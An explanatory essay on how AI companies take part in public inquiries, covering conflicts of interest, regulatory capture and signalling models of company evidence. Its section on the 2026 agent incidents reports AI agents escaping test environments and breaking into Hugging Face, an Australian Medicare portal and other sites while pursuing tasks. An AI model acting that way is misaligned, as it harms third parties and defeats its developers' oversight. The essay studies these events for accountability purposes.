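# AI Companies as Participants in Public Inquiries: Conflicts of Interest and the Independence of Evidence

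## What public inquiries are and how companies take part in them

On 22 September 2026, a House of Commons committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a session on AI security. One of the sample questions in UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) was whether AI companies should decide for themselves when a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing. The companies have many of the facts relevant to this question, and they stand to gain or lose from the answer.

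Broadly, a public inquiry is any official investigation that gathers evidence and reports publicly. British usage is often narrower. *Public inquiries*, an explainer from the London think tank the Institute for Government, reserves the term for investigations that a minister sets up and an independent body carries out. The broad sense suits AI better because many kinds of body are now examining it. In August 2026, Australia alone had a new joint committee of the federal parliament, a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, a New South Wales inquiry into data centres and a forthcoming royal commission in South Australia, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, by the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026). A frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) may have to deal with several such bodies at once.

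### Who investigates, and with what powers

| Body | Who sets it up | What it can demand | What its findings do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee | A parliament, from its own members | Witnesses and papers, at least in principle | Recommend; the government replies |
| Royal commission | The Crown's representative, on the government's advice | Depends on the statute behind it | Recommend |
| Statutory inquiry (Britain) | A minister | Testimony, documents, objects for testing | Establish facts and often recommend |
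| Government consultation | A department | Nothing; replies are voluntary | Inform the department's own policy |
| Expert advisory panel | A minister or department | Usually nothing | Advise |
| Regulator's investigation | The regulator, under its statute | Information within its remit, often under penalty | Can lead to orders or fines |

A select committee is a group of legislators who examine a subject, take evidence and report to parliament. Both Houses of Australia's parliament resolved to set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, with members from the government and the opposition. Webb and colleagues give 14 September as the closing date for submissions and 30 November as the deadline for the final report, so outsiders had under four weeks to write. A company with permanent policy staff can meet that deadline more easily than a charity can. Committee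 reports are not binding. An earlier Senate committee on AI reported in late 2024, and the government tabled its response in April 2026.

Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* provides for a more formal kind of inquiry. A minister may set one up where "particular events" have caused or could cause public concern, so general unease about AI would probably not be enough. The minister appoints the panel and sets its terms of reference, which define what it may investigate, and can amend them later. The panel cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it can make findings of fact from which readers might infer liability. According to the official *Inquiries Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the aim is to restore public confidence and prevent a recurrence. The House of Commons Library lists limits on the government's discretionary control as an advantage of statutory inquiries over non-statutory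 ones. A minister can still end a statutory inquiry early, although the Institute for Government notes that no minister has ever done so. Completed inquiries launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average.

South Australia's royal commission has about nine months to do its work. The state government wants it to propose policy rather than look back at events from a legal perspective, according to the South Australian Government's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*. Companies therefore take part as experts on a market in which they hope to sell, rather than defending their record as they would in an inquiry into a past event. Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026) reports that the terms of reference leave out infrastructure such as data centres, so even good evidence on data centres will fall outside the commission's scope.

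Consultations and regulators' investigations are at opposite extremes in their power over companies. A department running a consultation cannot compel or punish anyone, so one would expect companies to write to it at length. A company under investigation knows the regulator can penalize it, so one would expect it to send its lawyers and volunteer little.

### The roles a company can hold

A company can take part in a public inquiry in many ways, from being investigated to writing the conclusions. The subject of an investigation has the least influence, because its conduct is the evidence and other people decide where to look. But British inquiries must send a warning letter to anyone the report may criticise, and the recipient may respond before publication, a step lawyers call Maxwellisation. The Institute for Government observes that recipients can take considerable time over it.

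A company that makes a written submission, a document given to the inquiry as evidence, chooses what to include and what to leave out, but has no say in how the inquiry uses it. A witness at a hearing has less control, because the members choose the questions, but gets their attention. The transcript usually records evasions as well as answers. The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026) lists industry roundtables and targeted consultations among the South Australian commission's plans. These are less formal, and a remark at a roundtable may leave much less of a record than an answer at a hearing.

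In British statutory inquiries, the chair can grant the formal status of core participant to people and organisations that played a large part in the events or have a large stake in the outcome. Core participants have rights such as seeing documents in advance, so a company with that status can prepare a reply to other people's evidence as well as give its own.

An adviser helps the inquiry interpret the material it receives, including submissions from the company's rivals and critics. The British act calls such advisers assessors, and section 11 requires only that they have expertise. The act's bar on interested persons, in section 9, covers only panel members. This looks like a weak point for any inquiry into frontier AI, because much of the expertise is in or near a handful of companies.

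Panel members decide what the evidence shows. Drafters write the words that others adopt in a report, a code of practice or a technical standard, and a drafter may have more influence than a panel member who only comments on a finished text. Companies do not sit on inquiry panels themselves, but people with ties to them do. Under section 9, a minister must not appoint anyone with a direct interest in the matter or a close association with an interested party, unless nobody could reasonably think that the tie affects the panel's impartiality. Candidates must declare such ties. A minister who knew of a tie when making the appointment cannot later dismiss the member because of it.

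South Australia's commission falls outside the British act, but it shows how hard that decision can be. The chair, Iain Ross, is a former Federal Court judge and a former assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions. A second commissioner, Kate Pounder, was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, the industry's representative body. The South Australian Government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) says she "has worked with OpenAI" but does not give dates or describe the work. Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire* describes it as local policy work. Emails released by the federal industry department, DISR (2026), under freedom of information law show that Pounder wrote from an OpenAI address in August 2025, offering a brief on a company announcement and inviting a comment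 from a minister. The third commissioner, the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning, is also a general partner at AIX Ventures and a member of the technical staff at Moonlake AI, according to Information Age. The government's short biography of him mentions neither post.

The South Australian government has its own ties to AI companies. InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026) reports that the government recently signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on skills, research and investment, and that the Premier announced the commission after returning from meetings in the United States with OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple.

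None of this shows that anyone's judgement has been compromised. Commissioners who had never worked in or around the industry would know less about it, and Ross's union background may influence the commission in another direction. Still, readers of the commission's eventual findings on companies like OpenAI would want to know when Pounder's work for OpenAI began and whether it has ended.

### Conflicts of interest

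The terms usually used to judge such ties come from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished a professional's primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from secondary interests such as financial gain. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one. Fung and Thompson, in *Conflict of interest in government*, apply this framework to public officials, whose primary interest is the public interest that their role obliges them to serve.

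*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, by a medical committee of the US National Academies, builds on this by defining a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. By that definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone is influenced, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Most secondary interests are legitimate in themselves.

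People with a conflict of interest often say that others should judge them by their record or the quality of their results. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that those who depend on a decision often cannot check it, and that those who can check it may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, where trust in the person decides the matter. All of this applies to a legislator reading a company's account of its own safety tests.

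Unlike a doctor, a company that files a submission is not expected to be neutral. It owes the inquiry a truthful account, and its commercial interest can distort that account, but readers know whose case they are reading and can discount it. An adviser or panel member owes the inquiry impartial judgement, so a consultancy fee that would be unremarkable for someone who helped write a submission is a serious matter for someone who helped write a finding. The fee's influence is also harder for readers to discount in a finding, because it is published in the inquiry's name.

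### Regulatory capture and information capture

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, and people often make it loosely. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, arguing that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler also held that researchers should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that this makes capture far too easy to find, because any regulation redistributes income and so always benefits someone.

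Their own definition is stricter: capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges it should

1. set out an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could defeat;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

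Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an industry's benefiting from a rule is not enough to show capture, because coincidence, official error or sound policy could produce the same result. One of their cautionary examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the railroads could make use of the commission it had created. Later writers have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one lawyer, who may have had an interest in the matter, expected capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error.

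For an inquiry into AI, part of the third step is fairly easy, because companies often put their wishes in writing and inquiries usually publish them. Showing that those wishes caused a recommendation is harder. The first step is also harder. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, but there is often no such statute yet on frontier AI, which may be why the inquiry was set up. Since most inquiries only make recommendations, a company that sways a report in its favour still has to get the recommendation adopted.

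Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but leaves some, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new regime. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats the likelihood that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant for them as one reason to leave AI mostly to the general law of contract, tort and fraud. Taken alone, that reason supports Dickinson's conclusion only if the capture would be strong. Weakly captured regulation still has some public benefit, so weak capture is a reason to repair regulation rather than forgo it.

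*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture, in which parties gain control of rule-making in American agencies by overwhelming them with letters, calls, meetings, memoranda, formal comments and petitions to reconsider. The agency must by law consider everything it receives, and participants have little reason to be brief, which Wagner calls filter failure. As the record grows longer and more technical, groups with less money drop out, and the agency loses the people who would have identified the unimportant material. A party can therefore win by wearing down its opponents without persuading them. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the dominant participants have no wish to manipulate anyone, so an episode could count as information capture without meeting the Carpenter and Moss test.

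The argument needs some adjustment to fit a parliamentary inquiry. A committee can set a word limit and ignore what it likes, so flooding it with information should work less well. With frontier AI, too little information is a problem as often as too much, because the company holds the test results and incident logs and the committee sees what the company selects. It makes sense for the term to cover control through selection as well as through volume and complexity.

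### Accuracy, completeness and independence

In disputes about company evidence, people often fail to distinguish between accuracy, completeness and independence. Evidence is accurate if what it states is true. It is complete if it omits nothing that would change the conclusion. It is independent if no party with a stake in the result controls how it is produced, selected or interpreted.

A company may accurately tell a committee that its new model passed a test for dangerous capabilities, but the evidence is incomplete if the company leaves out a second test that the model failed. Reporting both tests may make the evidence complete, but it is still not independent, because the company chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a pass. An outside laboratory's result could be independent but wrong. A company therefore can't answer a complaint about independence by showing that its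 figures are correct, and its interest in the result isn't proof that any figure is false.

Independence can also be partial. When the chair of a statutory inquiry orders a company to hand over its internal files, the company has produced the evidence but has much less control over which files are selected. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, also received an invitation from the Commons committee in September 2026. It interprets its own results, but it relies largely on access that developers grant voluntarily, which leaves them some control over what it can produce. Academics and campaigners have stakes too. The National Academies committee counts recognition and professional advancement among secondary interests. It says that policies focus on money because money is easier to measure, and does not suggest that money corrupts more.

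Under section 19 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister or chair may restrict publication of evidence after weighing, among other things, the damage from disclosing commercially sensitive information. The public may then see only part of the record, even if the panel has all of it.

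## Why inquiries invite AI companies

There are four arguments for inviting AI companies to give evidence to an inquiry into frontier AI, even though their evidence is not independent. The companies have facts that nobody else has. Fairness requires an inquiry to hear from those it may criticise or whose conduct it may restrict. Rules drafted without the companies' input may not work. And anyone can later hold a company to an answer it gave in public. These arguments justify different things, though people tend to treat them as one. The first, for instance, justifies asking for a company's records but not letting the company comment on a draft report.

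### Facts that only the developer has

| Subject | What only the developer can supply | What outsiders can find out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The full record of what it collected and filtered out | Fragments, mostly from passages that a model reproduces |
| Testing | All internal results, including unpublished ones | How a released model behaves in their own tests |
| Incidents | Logs of what a system did, and when staff noticed | Traces on public websites and in victims' own records |
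| Unreleased models | Which ones exist and what they can do | Very little without a leak |
| Spending on safety | Budgets, staffing and the share of computing power | Rough guesses from papers, job advertisements and former employees |

Outsiders are best able to assess products already on sale and least able to assess those a company is still developing. This is a problem for legislators because a model can now do damage before its release, which gives them a reason to rely on the developer for evidence. But when only the developer knows a fact, it also decides whether and when anyone else learns it. The events of summer and autumn 2026 are a good test of both the argument for relying on developers and this objection.

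### The agent incidents of 2026

In those months, several developers found that their AI agents (systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own) had entered other organisations' computer systems during training or testing.

The first company to disclose an attack publicly was a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and reported an intrusion on 16 July. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the company's confirmation that an AI agent had powered the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models responsible were its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI system acted on its own in ‘unprecedented’ hack*). Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, found by reviewing 141,006 test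 runs, and Meta disclosed one on 5 August. These dates come from The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Google also found similar behaviour. According to Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, Anthropic, Google and Meta searched for such incidents because of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The Next Web observed in August that the companies had disclosed every incident themselves and that no regulator had caught one. Given Hugging Face's announcement, that was already a little generous to OpenAI, and later findings made it more so. By 25 September, Seetharaman and colleagues had counted more than 15 incidents linked to OpenAI, many of which outside researchers had uncovered. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that researchers had found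 the agents on at least 12 more websites. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used a Portuguese web archive and a public database of web requests. They found failed attempts to break into a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada, but no case in those data of agents obtaining anything that wasn't already public.

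Outsiders can establish a good deal, but only where an agent happens to leave a public trace. They could not have known that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed this in a technical report. Outsiders also could not search the company's records. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations and was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The company's own knowledge was also limited. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) noted that its employees did not know about the Hugging Face intrusion for several days.

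Australian officials were the most dependent on the company. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports, from the company's statement, that in June OpenAI set an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. On 19 June, Australian time, the model got into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics portal, a website run by the federal agency Services Australia.

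Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. Agency staff picked up the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days in all to reach the Prime Minister's office, and Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. He called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

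OpenAI's delay of almost three months involved two failures. For up to 54 days the company apparently did not know what its model had done, and for at least 29 more it knew and did not tell Australia. An inquiry would want to ask why nobody was watching the model closely enough during the first period, and who decided when to send the email during the second. The date on which OpenAI found out comes from OpenAI itself, so even the length of the second delay depends partly on the company's account. The government was responsible for the last two weeks before the public heard, although a call to the right official would probably have shortened them.

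Going by the published timeline, Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. The company also told it whose agent was responsible and what the agent had been looking for. Once officials knew where to look, they could check some of this. Services Australia's security staff confirmed the vulnerability, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Even an official who distrusted everything in OpenAI's email could therefore have used it to decide what to investigate.

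But OpenAI also decided when Australia would find out. Information Age reports that government staff worried the company might announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI had the same freedom with other victims. It notified them on a rolling basis and published anonymised summaries, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Two people familiar with OpenAI's internal investigation told Seetharaman and colleagues that company lawyers had shaped the investigation. Reuters had earlier reported that the lawyers discouraged investigators from widening it, which OpenAI denies.

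OpenAI's control extended to how the evidence was interpreted. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies (roughly, methods their developers did not want) to solve hard tasks. The second interpretation is less flattering, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it, but outsiders had limited means of testing either one. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company's technical report had essentially no verbatim model reasoning, unlike a parallel report by the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research.

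Anthropic's disclosure has similar weaknesses. The company conducted its own review, and US lawmakers complained to both Anthropic and OpenAI, in almost the same words, that they had not released the relevant logs. Stan (2026), in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*, notes that both companies were also pressing the Australian government to let them train AI on more Australian content. Nothing published connects that campaign with the late email, but it gave the companies a reason to be reluctant to give the government bad news.

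The objection therefore describes accurately what happened, but officials would not necessarily have done better without the company, since they had no other source on the events of June. An inquiry can reduce the problem by asking for logs and dated internal messages instead of a narrative, and by comparing them with what victims and outside researchers have found. The argument that a company holds unique facts justifies asking it for this evidence. It does not entitle the company to interpret the facts, and it is weak wherever outsiders can get the same information themselves.

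### Hearing those who may be criticised or bound

Fairness is a reason to hear a company even if it has no useful information. An official finding of negligence can lead to lost contracts and lawsuits, and a panel that has heard only the accusers is more likely to reach the wrong finding.

British statutory inquiries use warning letters to give people a chance to answer criticism. Under rule 13 of the Inquiry Rules 2006, the chair may send a letter to anyone who faces criticism in the evidence or may face it in the report. The same rule bars the report from making any explicit or significant criticism of a person who has not had a letter and a reasonable chance to reply. Under rule 15, the letter must state the proposed criticism, the facts that the chair thinks support it and the evidence for those facts. Australian Senate committees have a looser equivalent. Under resolutions that the Senate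 passed in 1988, a committee must give people a reasonable opportunity to see and answer evidence that reflects adversely on them.

Suppose a British statutory inquiry had examined the Medicare case and planned to find that OpenAI was too slow to give notice. It would have set out the gap between 12 August and 10 September in a warning letter to the company. OpenAI might have replied that its engineers needed time to confirm the finding, or that the government took another nine days to inform its most senior people. The panel could have added the second point to its report, rejected the first for lack of evidence and left its criticism unchanged. The recipient of a warning letter can correct an error or supply a missing document, but it cannot veto a finding and has no right to negotiate the wording or to see parts of the draft that do not concern it.

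A company with a large legal team can answer a two-page warning letter with two hundred pages, and a tired panel may soften a sentence to avoid the argument. The letters are confidential, so readers of the final report usually can't tell what a recipient managed to change. The warning rule also protects people who may face criticism but gives nothing comparable to people the company may have harmed, such as the operator of a small website that an agent defaced. These are good reasons to set a short deadline for replies and to hear from those who may have been harmed. They do not justify skipping the warning, because a panel that has got a date or a document wrong would much rather learn it before publication.

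A company that may only be bound by new rules has a weaker claim to be heard than one that the inquiry may criticise. Legislatures regularly bind people without hearing from each of them, as when they change a speed limit. A frontier AI company can argue that there are very few companies like it, so a rule on frontier models comes close to naming it. That seems a fair reason to let it put its case in writing, but fairness alone seems unlikely to entitle it to more of a hearing than the charities, authors and smaller firms that the same rules would affect.

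### Rules that work in practice

People who run a system often know where a rule about it will fail, and the 2026 incidents provide several examples. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model, so a law that covered only models on the market would have missed it. Constantin reports doubt about whether Europe's existing rules cover such models. A duty to report security breaches would probably not cover what OpenAI calls "agent spam", the posts that its agents left on other people's sites. A law that applied only to developers might also miss their contractors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used the same testing firm, Irregular, which told Reuters that a misconfigured environment was behind the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Government drafters would have struggled to anticipate these gaps a year earlier.

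A company has a strong incentive to call an inconvenient rule unworkable, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether complying would be impossible or just expensive. In June, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. That may be sound advice, but it would also let OpenAI keep deciding whether to release its models.

A committee can partly overcome this by asking a company which clause fails, in what situation, at what cost, and what wording would achieve the same purpose. Former employees, testing firms and rival developers can then say whether the answer is plausible, though rivals may share an interest in a weak rule. People outside the AI industry also have practical knowledge. For example, an email to Services Australia's tip-off inbox would have satisfied, on paper, a law that told developers to "notify the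 affected organisation". The people most likely to spot that flaw work at Services Australia. The argument therefore supports showing a draft law to the companies and to the people who would receive the notices, but not letting either group write it.

### Answers on the record

Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs the Australian Senate's inquiry into AI and data centres, put the fourth argument most simply when she said that the public "has a right to know what went on here", as Stan reported. A published answer also commits the company to a version of events. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents and had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent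 safety checks of AI companies* (2026). If OpenAI lobbies against a reporting bill in 2027, the committee can quote Kwon's answer. An inspector could also check his claim about monitoring.

The Medicare case shows why such a record is useful. On 10 September OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as Gibson recounts. The review was still under way, so this may be an honest correction. But whether the model accessed credentials matters to anyone securing the portal, and people outside the two organisations can see the change only because both texts became public.

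Neither text was evidence to an inquiry, and companies already publish blog posts that journalists compare. An invitation adds to this mainly by letting the inquiry choose the questions, although a well-briefed witness may say nothing that was not in the company's last post. When OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, it declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted them or whether they showed real people. A reporter can only print such a refusal, but a committee can ask again in public, request a written answer and comment on the refusal in its report.

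Narrow questions help inquiries get specific answers that can be checked. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic on 10 August. The OpenAI letter had 23 numbered questions, including when the company could have halted the incident, how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its limits, and what OpenAI still did not know. The lawmakers were in the minority and could not compel a reply. Even so, a company would find it difficult to answer the question about how often models exceeded their limits with a general statement about its commitment to safety, and a later leak or log could expose a false figure.

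Testimony can be held against witnesses only in a limited sense. Parliamentary privilege, which protects what witnesses tell a committee, largely stops Australian and British courts from using that testimony to prove a case against them. Someone suing OpenAI over the Medicare portal could not rely on Kwon's answers to establish fault and would need the underlying documents. The consequences of a bad answer are mostly political, although a parliament can treat deliberately misleading a committee as contempt. The privilege exists because witnesses who feared a lawsuit over every sentence would say as little as possible.

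## When evidence from an interested party can be relied on

A committee with a company's answer on the record must still decide how much to believe. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, often with a salesman and a buyer in mind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their theory into two classes. In one, a speaker can say anything without penalty; in the other, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses. Company evidence usually mixes the two. For example, a submission might include both an unsupported statement that a risk is low and a dated log of test results that an expert can check.

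### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed party can credibly tell a decision-maker who wants a slightly different outcome. Suppose a risk has a severity between 0 and 1. The company knows the figure, and the inquiry knows only that every value is equally likely. The inquiry picks a response, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to match the severity. The company wants a response 0.1 lower than the severity. It still wants some response, since a disaster would hurt it too. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response it gets and the response it wants.

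If the inquiry knew about the bias and added 0.1 to whatever the company reported, a company that faced a severity of 0.6 and wanted a response of 0.5 would report 0.4. If the inquiry added 0.2 instead, the company would report 0.3. Readers can discount a submission when they know whose case it makes, but a company that expects the discount can allow for it in advance, so its exact figures become meaningless.

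Vaguer messages can survive. With a gap of 0.1, the company can credibly send at most two: "low", for severities from 0 to 0.7, and "high", for 0.7 to 1. The inquiry answers each with the middle of its range, so "low" gets a response of 0.35 and "high" gets 0.85. The boundary has to be where the company doesn't care which message it sends. At a severity of 0.7 it wants a response of 0.6, and

- "low" gives 0.35, which is 0.25 too weak for the company;
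- "high" gives 0.85, which is 0.25 too strong.

Both losses are 0.25² = 0.0625. The company slightly prefers "low" at 0.69 and "high" at 0.71, so it has no reason to send the wrong message anywhere on the scale.

Without evidence, the inquiry would respond at 0.5, and its average squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. With the two messages, the squared error within a range of length L averages L²/12, and a severity falls in that range with probability L. The overall average is therefore (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. So the company's evidence is useful even though the company is biased and nobody can check what it says.

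A third message is impossible at this gap. Going up the scale, each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the gap, here 0.4, and three ranges that shrink so fast cannot fit between 0 and 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general formulas for a speaker who wants a stronger response than the listener does. Reversed for a company that wants a weaker one, they produce these figures:

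| Gap between company and inquiry | Most messages the company can credibly send | Severities covered by the most serious message | Inquiry's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | No separate message | 0.083 |

Once the gap reaches 0.25, the company would say the same thing whatever the truth, so the inquiry learns nothing from it. These results are also best cases, because at any gap the inquiry may ignore the company and the company may talk at random, and neither then has a reason to change.

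An inquiry learns much more from a company's admission against interest than from its reassurance. With a gap of 0.2, a report of "high" means the severity is in the top tenth of the scale, while "low" rules out only that tenth. A committee can therefore take a company almost literally when it calls a risk serious, but may learn almost nothing when it calls a risk small.

How far the parties' interests diverge also depends on the question. OpenAI and Services Australia presumably both wanted the hole in the Medicare statistics portal closed, so their interests were fairly close on how the model got in. They were further apart on whether OpenAI had taken too long to report it. A committee that judges a witness "credible" or "not credible" on every question ignores that difference.

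The company also loses from its own lack of credibility. In the example with a gap of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041. If it could bind itself to always report the exact severity, its average loss would be only 0.01, because the inquiry's response would always be 0.1 from what the company wanted. A company that understood this would agree, before knowing a test's result, to publish it, though it would regret agreeing if the result turned out to be bad.

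Taking evidence in public may widen the gap between the company's interests and the inquiry's. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) adds onlookers to the Crawford and Sobel model, and in one case a gap of δ becomes δ + δ². A gap of 0.08, which allows at most three distinct messages, would become 0.0864, which allows at most two. Investors and customers listen to hearings, so a company may well be franker in a private briefing, though nobody outside could later hold it to what it said there.

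In the laboratory experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, speakers reveal less as their interests diverge from the listener's, but often more than this theory predicts. When the same researchers tested eight language models as speakers, the models mostly reported the true figure plus their own bias, so a listener could recover the true figure by subtracting the bias. These results are not a safe guide to how candid a submission will be after a policy team and its lawyers have revised it for weeks.

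### Documents, and what silence means

Documents can do much better than claims. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed what the paper calls games of persuasion, in which an interested party such as a regulated firm selects what to show a regulator but cannot falsify it. Suppose the company has one test result, again a severity between 0 and 1, and everyone knows that it has one. This time the company just wants the inquiry's estimate to be as low as possible. (With bare claims, that company would be in the bottom row of the table, and its word would be worthless.)

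Suppose a company's result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If the inquiry treats silence as neutral and guesses 0.5, any company with a result below 0.5 will disclose it. The silent companies then have results above 0.5, which average 0.75, so the inquiry should raise its guess to 0.75. Now a company with a result of 0.6 would rather disclose it. The guess rises to 0.875, then to 0.9375, until only a company with the worst possible result gains nothing by disclosing it. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument in 1981. It also applies to vague statements. If a company says only that its model "meets or exceeds" a safety standard, a sceptical listener will infer that the model barely meets it.

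The result depends on a demanding assumption, which Milgrom acknowledges. The listener must be able to check both the documents and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI had an internal record of the Medicare incident, but Services Australia had heard nothing. Officials could not treat that silence as bad news because they did not know OpenAI had anything to report.

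*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and later papers analyze what happens when the listener is unsure whether the information exists. Suppose the company has a test result with probability 0.5 and cannot prove it when it has none. A company with a bad result can then keep quiet, and the listener cannot tell it apart from a company that never ran the test.

In the uniform case the company hides every result above 0.59, roughly the worst 41 per cent. Suppose there are 1,000 such companies. About 500 have no result, and their true severities average 0.5. About 207 more hide a result above 0.59, and their severities average 0.79. The average over all the silent companies is (500 × 0.5 + 207 × 0.79)/707, or about 0.59. That is the inquiry's best guess when it hears nothing, so a company whose result is exactly 0.59 does equally well by hiding it or showing it.

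If p is the probability that the company has no result, the hidden share of results is √p/(1 + √p), from the equation in Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. The same equation gives the other columns here:

| Chance that the company has a result | Results it hides | How often a hidden result exists | Chance that silence conceals a result |
|---|---|---|---|
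| 50% | Worst 41% | 21% of cases | 29% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 22% of cases | 68% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 9% of cases | 90% |

A company that has a 90 per cent chance of holding a test result hides a smaller share of its results than one with a 50 per cent chance, but it has results more often, so the inquiry encounters a hidden result about equally often in both cases. The inquiry should, however, be more suspicious of silence when the company is more likely to have a result. If a company says nothing about a test that is standard across the industry, it has usually run the test and withheld the result, but if the test is unusual, the company probably never ran it.

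This is a reason for a committee to ask for a list of tests before asking for results. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A list of every dangerous-capability test run on a model, with dates but no results, doesn't directly show how risky the model is, but once the committee has it, the company can no longer pretend that it never ran a test the model failed. The company could respond by running fewer tests, so the committee would also need to ask what it chose not to test. The disclosure models above miss this response because they take the chance of having a result as given.

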